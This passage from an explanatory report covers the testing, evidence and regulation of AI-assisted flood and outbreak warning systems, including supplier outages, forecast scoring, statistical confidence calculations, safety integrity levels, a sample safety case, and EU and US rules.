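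His account suggests that repeated warnings can work if they show that the danger is growing. The local forecast office had made this harder by labeling all its flash flood warnings at least "considerable", because warnings at the lowest level don't reach phones. As a result, the label no longer distinguished dangerous nights from ordinary ones. Abdul-Akeem Sadiq, a professor at the University of Central Florida, recommends more specific alerts and a public explanation when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. An explanation takes little effort, and without one people may conclude that the forecasters are incompetent.

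### Relying on one alert supplier

In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED for towns and counties across the United States. Crisis24, which runs the service, confirmed the attack and abandoned the damaged platform. It rebuilt the service elsewhere from a backup dated March 31, 2025, so residents who had signed up after that date had to register again. The attackers also stole users' contact details and passwords.

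A city that shares a supplier with hundreds of other places can lose service when they do, even if its own sensors, software and staff are in good order. The city's own records won't show this risk. The Weather Service's phone alerts go through a separate federal system and do not depend on CodeRED. But a county that uses its supplier's software to write messages for the federal system could lose both the supplier's alerts and its own access to the federal system at once. The fault in Los Angeles also arose in private software that connected the county to the federal system.

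CodeRED was working again in Kerr County by July 2026, when subscribers received texts about the flood. The county had approved a contract for a replacement the month before. According to Satija and Grunau, it had no plan yet to encourage people to sign up. Changing suppliers can shrink an alert list if people have to register again, even if the new software is better. If 30% of households were on the old list and only half of them registered again, the county's texts would reach 15%. A city can reduce this risk by keeping its own up-to-date copy of the list and regularly sending test messages through a second route that staff can use without the main supplier.

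## How such systems are tested, approved and regulated

Most cities can start using a flood model or an outbreak detector without a regulator's approval. They rely mainly on checks that agencies run on their own systems, some every day and others only after a disaster. These checks can reveal frequent false alarms fairly quickly, but showing that a system rarely misses a serious event can take decades.

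### Checking forecasts against what happened

Weather services routinely compare their forecasts with what happened. Under World Meteorological Organization (WMO) procedures, the largest forecasting centres calculate a common set of scores in the same way and share the results. A centre can then see fairly quickly whether a new model is worse than its old one or one used abroad.

Scoring forecasts works best for quantities that change every day. Suppose a service forecasts rain for 100 towns each day, and each town gets more than 50 mm on one day in 1,000. In a year the service will have 36,500 forecasts to score but only about 36 cases of heavy rain, perhaps from a dozen storms. Its heavy-rain forecasts could therefore get worse for years before anyone noticed, even though a fault in its temperature forecasts could show up within weeks.

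Warnings are harder to score because issuing one can affect which events get recorded. A forecaster has a reason to phone a county that was warned and ask whether it flooded, but may not phone the others. Floods are then recorded more often where a warning was in force, which makes both recall and precision look better than they are. Street sensors avoid this bias because they record water whether or not anyone issued a warning.

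### The CDC's framework for outbreak detection

Health agencies have no equivalent of the daily scores for weather forecasts. The nearest thing in the United States is a 2004 guide from a CDC working group, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues. It explains how a health department should describe its system, measure its speed and errors, and record what the system achieves.

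Evaluators can measure an outbreak warning system's speed from when people are exposed to when officials intervene, with eight milestones in between. These include the first symptoms, the visit to a doctor or pharmacy, the arrival of the data, the automated alert and the start of an investigation. Better software mainly shortens the step before the alert. If data take four days to arrive, even a perfect detector that runs every morning can't raise an alert before the fourth day.

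To measure recall, the department needs to know about outbreaks its system missed. Buehler and colleagues suggest comparing two independent sources, as ecologists do to count animals. Suppose phone calls from doctors reveal 20 outbreaks in a year, software reveals 12, and 8 are on both lists. The software found 8 of the 20 that doctors reported, so its estimated recall is 40%. If it also found 40% of all outbreaks, there were 12 / 0.4 = 30 in total, and both sources missed six. But large outbreaks are easier for both doctors and software to notice, so the lists overlap more than they would if the sources were independent, and the estimate of recall is too high.

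Some departments justify a system by the reassurance it gives when it raises no alert. The usual measure is the negative predictive value, the probability that there is no outbreak when there is no alert. This is almost always high for rare events. In the first worked example, where the hazard strikes on 4 days a year, the detector has a negative predictive value of 99.9%, but a system that never raised an alert would score 98.9%. Buehler and colleagues more usefully require evidence that the system can detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials want to rule out.

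They also want departments to log every alert, the action that followed and its cost, and to record how each known outbreak was discovered. In England, only about 0.8% of statistical alarms lead to public health action, according to *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018). Staff may correctly decide that a real rise in illness needs no response, so this figure does not measure the alarms' precision.

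The framework sets no minimum recall or maximum number of false alarms, because the right balance depends on the local threat and the staff available. A department could follow it fully and still have a poor detector, although the department's own figures would show the poor performance.

### Silent trials, drills and reviews

A year-long silent trial on live data can measure a model's false alarm rate much more precisely than its miss rate. For example, if a flood model raises 18 false alarms on 361 quiet days, and the days are independent, its long-run false alarm rate is probably between 3% and 8%. If it also catches all four floods that year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, because a model with that miss rate would catch four in a row about 5% of the time.

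A silent trial also can't show how people will respond to warnings. An officer who has never had to close a road on the model's advice may hesitate the first time it's necessary. However, the warnings are easier to score because nobody acts on them, so no resulting restriction or evacuation changes the outcome.

Drills test the steps that a silent trial leaves out. A city can send a test message and measure the time from the officer's decision to the message's arrival on the first phone. A drill held at 11 a.m. on a date staff know in advance tests the equipment, but not whether anyone would answer at 4 a.m. on a holiday. A harder drill would start without notice, with one key person unreachable and the main alert supplier offline.

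Reviews after incidents provide the most detail. The inspector general's review of the Texas flood, for example, showed which messages reached phones. But reviewers know the outcome, so an ambiguous forecast can look clearer to them than it did at the time. They also mostly study disasters. If a county's officer sleeps through an alert and the storm turns out to be harmless, the county has the same weakness as one where people died, but it is much less likely to face an inquiry. Cities would learn more if they also reviewed false alarms, near misses and some warnings that worked.

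### Twenty-nine floods without a miss

Suppose a city wants to be 95% confident that its model misses at most one flood in ten. A model that misses exactly one in ten has a 0.9 chance of catching each flood. If floods are independent, its chance of catching n in a row is 0.9ⁿ. The city needs a run so long that such a model would manage it less than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

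The model must therefore catch 29 floods in a row. At two floods a year, this takes fourteen and a half years.

If the system misses one flood, the city needs 46 floods to reach the same confidence, and with two misses it needs 61, which would take more than 30 years. Even a good model can easily fail the shorter test, because one with a true miss rate of 5%, half of what the city allows, has only a 23% chance of catching 29 floods in a row.

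The model would also have to stay the same throughout, because a new version may perform differently. Strictly, the count starts again after each major update. The weather forecasts that feed the model will also change, probably several times in 14 years.

The city could make the more modest claim that the model misses at most three floods in ten. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nine floods in a row without a miss, or four and a half years at two floods a year. That level of reliability may be enough if the model supplements gauges and officers who already catch most floods.

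### Ways to gather evidence faster

Several cities could pool their results to finish the test sooner. Fifteen cities with two floods a year each would have 30 floods, enough to finish in one year if the floods are independent and the model works about equally well everywhere. If a typical storm floods three of the cities at once, they have only ten separate storms a year, and 29 storms take nearly three years. Pooling can also hide poor performance in one city. If the model misses 5% of floods in 14 of the cities and 50% in the last one, the overall miss rate is 8%, which meets the target. Each city should therefore also check its own results, even if it has only a handful of floods.

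Counting near misses provides more events from the same river. If the water comes close to the road ten times a year and floods it twice, counting both gives 12 events a year, and the test takes about two and a half years. This assumes that a model that forecasts high water well also forecasts floods well. It may not, for example if branches block a culvert only in the strongest flow. The city can check whether the model's errors grow as the water rises, which would be a warning sign.

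Simulation can produce thousands of test events quickly, but every simulation relies on assumptions about how events appear in the data. New York's simulated-outbreak test added invented cases to real emergency-room counts. Colón-González and colleagues also simulated the normal background data, using a regression fitted to English health data. In one of their scenarios, the parasite *Cryptosporidium* contaminates a public water supply for three days. They found that outbreaks with fewer than 1,000 people ill were unlikely to be detected.

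The result depends heavily on how many sick people see a doctor. The researchers' central estimate for ordinary family doctors was 2.3%, with a range from 1% to 5.6%, based on earlier studies and expert judgment. In the large urban area that they modelled, 64% of these consultations reached the surveillance system, and doctors recorded 75% of them as diarrhoea. The number of extra patients in the data from 1,000 illnesses is then

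1,000 × 0.023 × 0.64 × 0.75 ≈ 11

The figure is 5 or 27 at the ends of the range. The researchers ran their simulations with low, middle and high values, which is much better than relying on one guess. They also varied the starting date and found that a flu outbreak that began in July was detected sooner than one that began later in the year. But simulations cannot show whether the true share of patients lies within the assumed range. A local survey of how many people with diarrhoea see a doctor might improve the test more than running more simulations.

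### Failure targets from industrial safety

Engineers have long had to show that rarely used equipment, such as a valve that must shut off gas when the pressure gets too high, will work in an emergency. They call this functional safety, and the main international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on how often a safety function may fail. The table gives the limits for functions needed in an emergency no more than once a year. The last column applies the calculation for 29 floods to the most lenient limit at each level.

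| Level | Allowed chance of failure when needed | Successes in a row for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For functions that emergencies trigger more often, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one such failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A river that floods twice a year would flood about 23 times in that period. A model that misses one in ten of those floods would miss about two, so it would not meet even SIL 1 if each missed flood counts as a dangerous failure.

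Engineers estimate how often a valve or relay fails from the records of many similar parts, and test the installed ones regularly, so they don't have to wait for 2,995 emergencies. This works for parts that wear out or break at random. A flood model's misses are mostly what the standard calls systematic faults, because the same version will usually miss the same flood whenever it gets the same data. For software, the standard deals with these faults mainly by prescribing how to specify, review and test the program, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods start from an exact description of what the software must do, which is hard to write for a neural network that learned from examples.

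A vendor's claim that its flood system "meets SIL 2" may therefore be true of the sensor and the barrier motor but not of the forecast. A city can avoid this problem by using a simpler device as the final safeguard. At an underpass, a float switch could close the barrier when water reaches the road, regardless of the forecast. Engineers know how to assess a float switch and can test it with a bucket of water. The AI forecast would then serve to give the crew several hours to prepare. If it missed a flood, the crew would lose that time, but the switch would still close the road.

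### When the model or its data fail

A fallback procedure specifies what staff should use when the model or its data fail. For a flood model, this could be the city's gauge alarms and the national forecast. For an outbreak detector, it could be direct calls to hospitals and laboratories.

Staff first have to notice the failure. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend that health departments watch for interrupted data feeds and for drops in reporting by each laboratory and each disease. If a laboratory that usually sends 40 reports a day sends none, there is almost certainly a fault. But a laboratory that averages one report a day will send none in about 5% of three-day periods by chance (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The department could wait several days before it suspects a fault, or ask each laboratory to send a daily message even when it has no cases.

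A fallback matters most in the conditions that disable the model. Suppose a model catches 90% of floods when it has all its data, and a simple gauge alarm catches 60%. The table compares two levels of model availability, assuming the gauge alarm still works when the model does not.

| Model available during floods | Recall without a fallback | Recall with the gauge alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
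| 70% | 63% | 81% |

If the model and the alarm share a gauge or a phone mast, both may fail together, and most of this gain disappears. People can also lose the habit of using the older method. An officer who has followed a forecast screen for three years may no longer know which gauge shows trouble first, so staff should occasionally run a shift without the model.

### A safety case for an invented city

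A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways and chemical plants have used them for decades, and a city could write a short one for a flood model.

In this invented example, a city that already has gauge alarms at its underpasses wants to add a model that alerts the duty officer six hours before a flood. The developer trained the model on other rivers, so the city can test it on all 24 of its own floods from the past 12 years.

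| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives at least six hours' notice of at least six floods in ten, with no more than 20 false alarms a year. The gauge alarms continue to work as before. |
| Evidence | In a replay with the weather forecasts issued at the time, the model caught 20 of 24 floods. In a one-year silent trial it caught both floods and raised 14 false alarms. In an unannounced night drill, staff cut its data feed and the officer switched to the gauge alarms within ten minutes. |
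| Weakest point | Only one of the 24 floods was severe. |
| Conditions for switching it off | Its data are more than an hour old, or it misses three out of five successive floods. After any update, it runs silently until staff have repeated the replay. |

The evidence is strong enough for the claim, because a model that caught only six floods in ten would have about a 1% chance of catching 20 or more out of 24. The results would not support a claim of 90% recall, but the city doesn't need one because the gauge alarms remain in place. The model can still do harm if officers start to ignore those alarms when it predicts no flood. Neither the replay nor the silent trial tests for this, so the city should check for it in drills and after each flood.

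The three-miss rule can also give the wrong result. A model that misses one flood in six, as this one did in the replay, has about a 4% chance of missing three or more out of five. One that has deteriorated until it misses six in ten has a 68% chance of doing so. At two floods a year, the city would wait two and a half years for five floods, so it also needs quicker checks, such as a monthly comparison of forecast and measured water levels.

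When the model forecasts a deeper flood than any in the test, the officer should still get the alert, with a note that the forecast depth lies outside the tested range. Switching the model off in such cases would leave the officer without its warning before the worst flood the city has ever had.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act applies its main safety requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these appear in a closed list, Annex III. Flood, outbreak and air-quality warnings are not on the list, but two entries cover related uses. One is for AI that sorts emergency calls or dispatches emergency services. The other is for safety components in the operation of road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

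The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. This interpretation could still change, since the Commission invited comments until July 23, 2026, before formal adoption (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The table shows the examples closest to city warnings, some of which also appear on the Commission's *Essential Services* web page.

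| AI system | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Identifies flood-prone areas, monitors the weather or searches social media for signs of a disaster | Not high-risk |
| Interprets flood or wildfire data ahead of a likely emergency, to help a commander place equipment | On the list but exempt, because the task is preparatory |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
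| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Links water-level readings to lock management for road traffic | High-risk |
| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |

A forecast counts as high-risk under the emergency entry only if its developer specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send emergency services. On this reading, the list excludes Google's flash flood forecasts, the Dublin pilot, systems that search health data or the news for outbreaks, and air pollution forecasts. In Valencia, where flood calls overwhelmed the emergency line, an AI program that sorted those calls by urgency would have been high-risk, but the flood forecast would not.

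The exempt tool and the wildfire system are similar in that both help to place resources before or during an emergency and leave the final decision to people. The Commission also states that adding human review is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category. The difference seems to be how directly the output guides what staff do. A flood model could therefore become high-risk if a later version recommends where to send fire crews. Recommending where to send drainage crews may not count, because each country decides which services are emergency services.

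The infrastructure entry is also narrow because it applies only if a national government has designated the operator as a critical entity and the AI directly protects the infrastructure. Software that closes a flooded underpass could qualify if the road authority is on the national list. Software that only alerts an officer is a harder case, because the Commission's draft excludes tools that merely inform but includes some that detect danger.

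The Act also applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover a gauge alarm with a threshold that an engineer set by hand, however many people depend on it.

Under the Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act sets no limit on the share of floods a model may miss, even for high-risk systems, but the developer of a model classified as high-risk would have to document its accuracy. The published accounts of several city pilots omit this information.

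In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the requirements for systems on the Annex III list from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the requirements apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes.

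The July amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which now includes any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. The draft guidelines, which date from May, focus on the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The final version may have to explain how that focus fits with the new definition, which could matter for software that protects drivers more than the road.

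Even for ordinary warning systems, organisations that supply or use AI must support their staff's understanding of it, although the July amendments clarify that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A city could meet this duty by training its officers, for example, on what a 40% flood probability means and when to distrust the model.

### US federal rules and WMO guidance

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce the required safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training and human oversight. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless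 a senior official grants a waiver.

The memorandum has no category specifically for weather or outbreak warnings, so whether a system counts as high-impact depends on how an agency uses it. If the National Weather Service let an AI system decide when to send a flash flood warning to phones, the system would almost certainly be high-impact. An AI rain forecast that a forecaster reads beside radar and several other models probably would not be, because it is only one basis for the decision. Software that ranks health data for CDC staff to review would probably be excluded for the same reason. This leaves a gap if forecasters come to follow one AI model nearly all the time, because its output would then be the main basis for their warnings, whatever the written procedure says.

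The memorandum binds federal agencies, not states, cities or companies. Kerr County could buy an AI system to trigger its sirens without following these rules, but the federal forecasters who warn the same valley would have to follow them.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sets common methods for producing, checking and exchanging forecasts, but it does not license forecasting models. It has encouraged weather services to use AI alongside physics-based models. It also wants official warnings to come from national weather services, so that people don't receive conflicting instructions. A technology company that publishes its own flood forecasts does not have to calculate the WMO's standard scores, so a city that wants to compare those forecasts with the national ones may have to calculate them itself.
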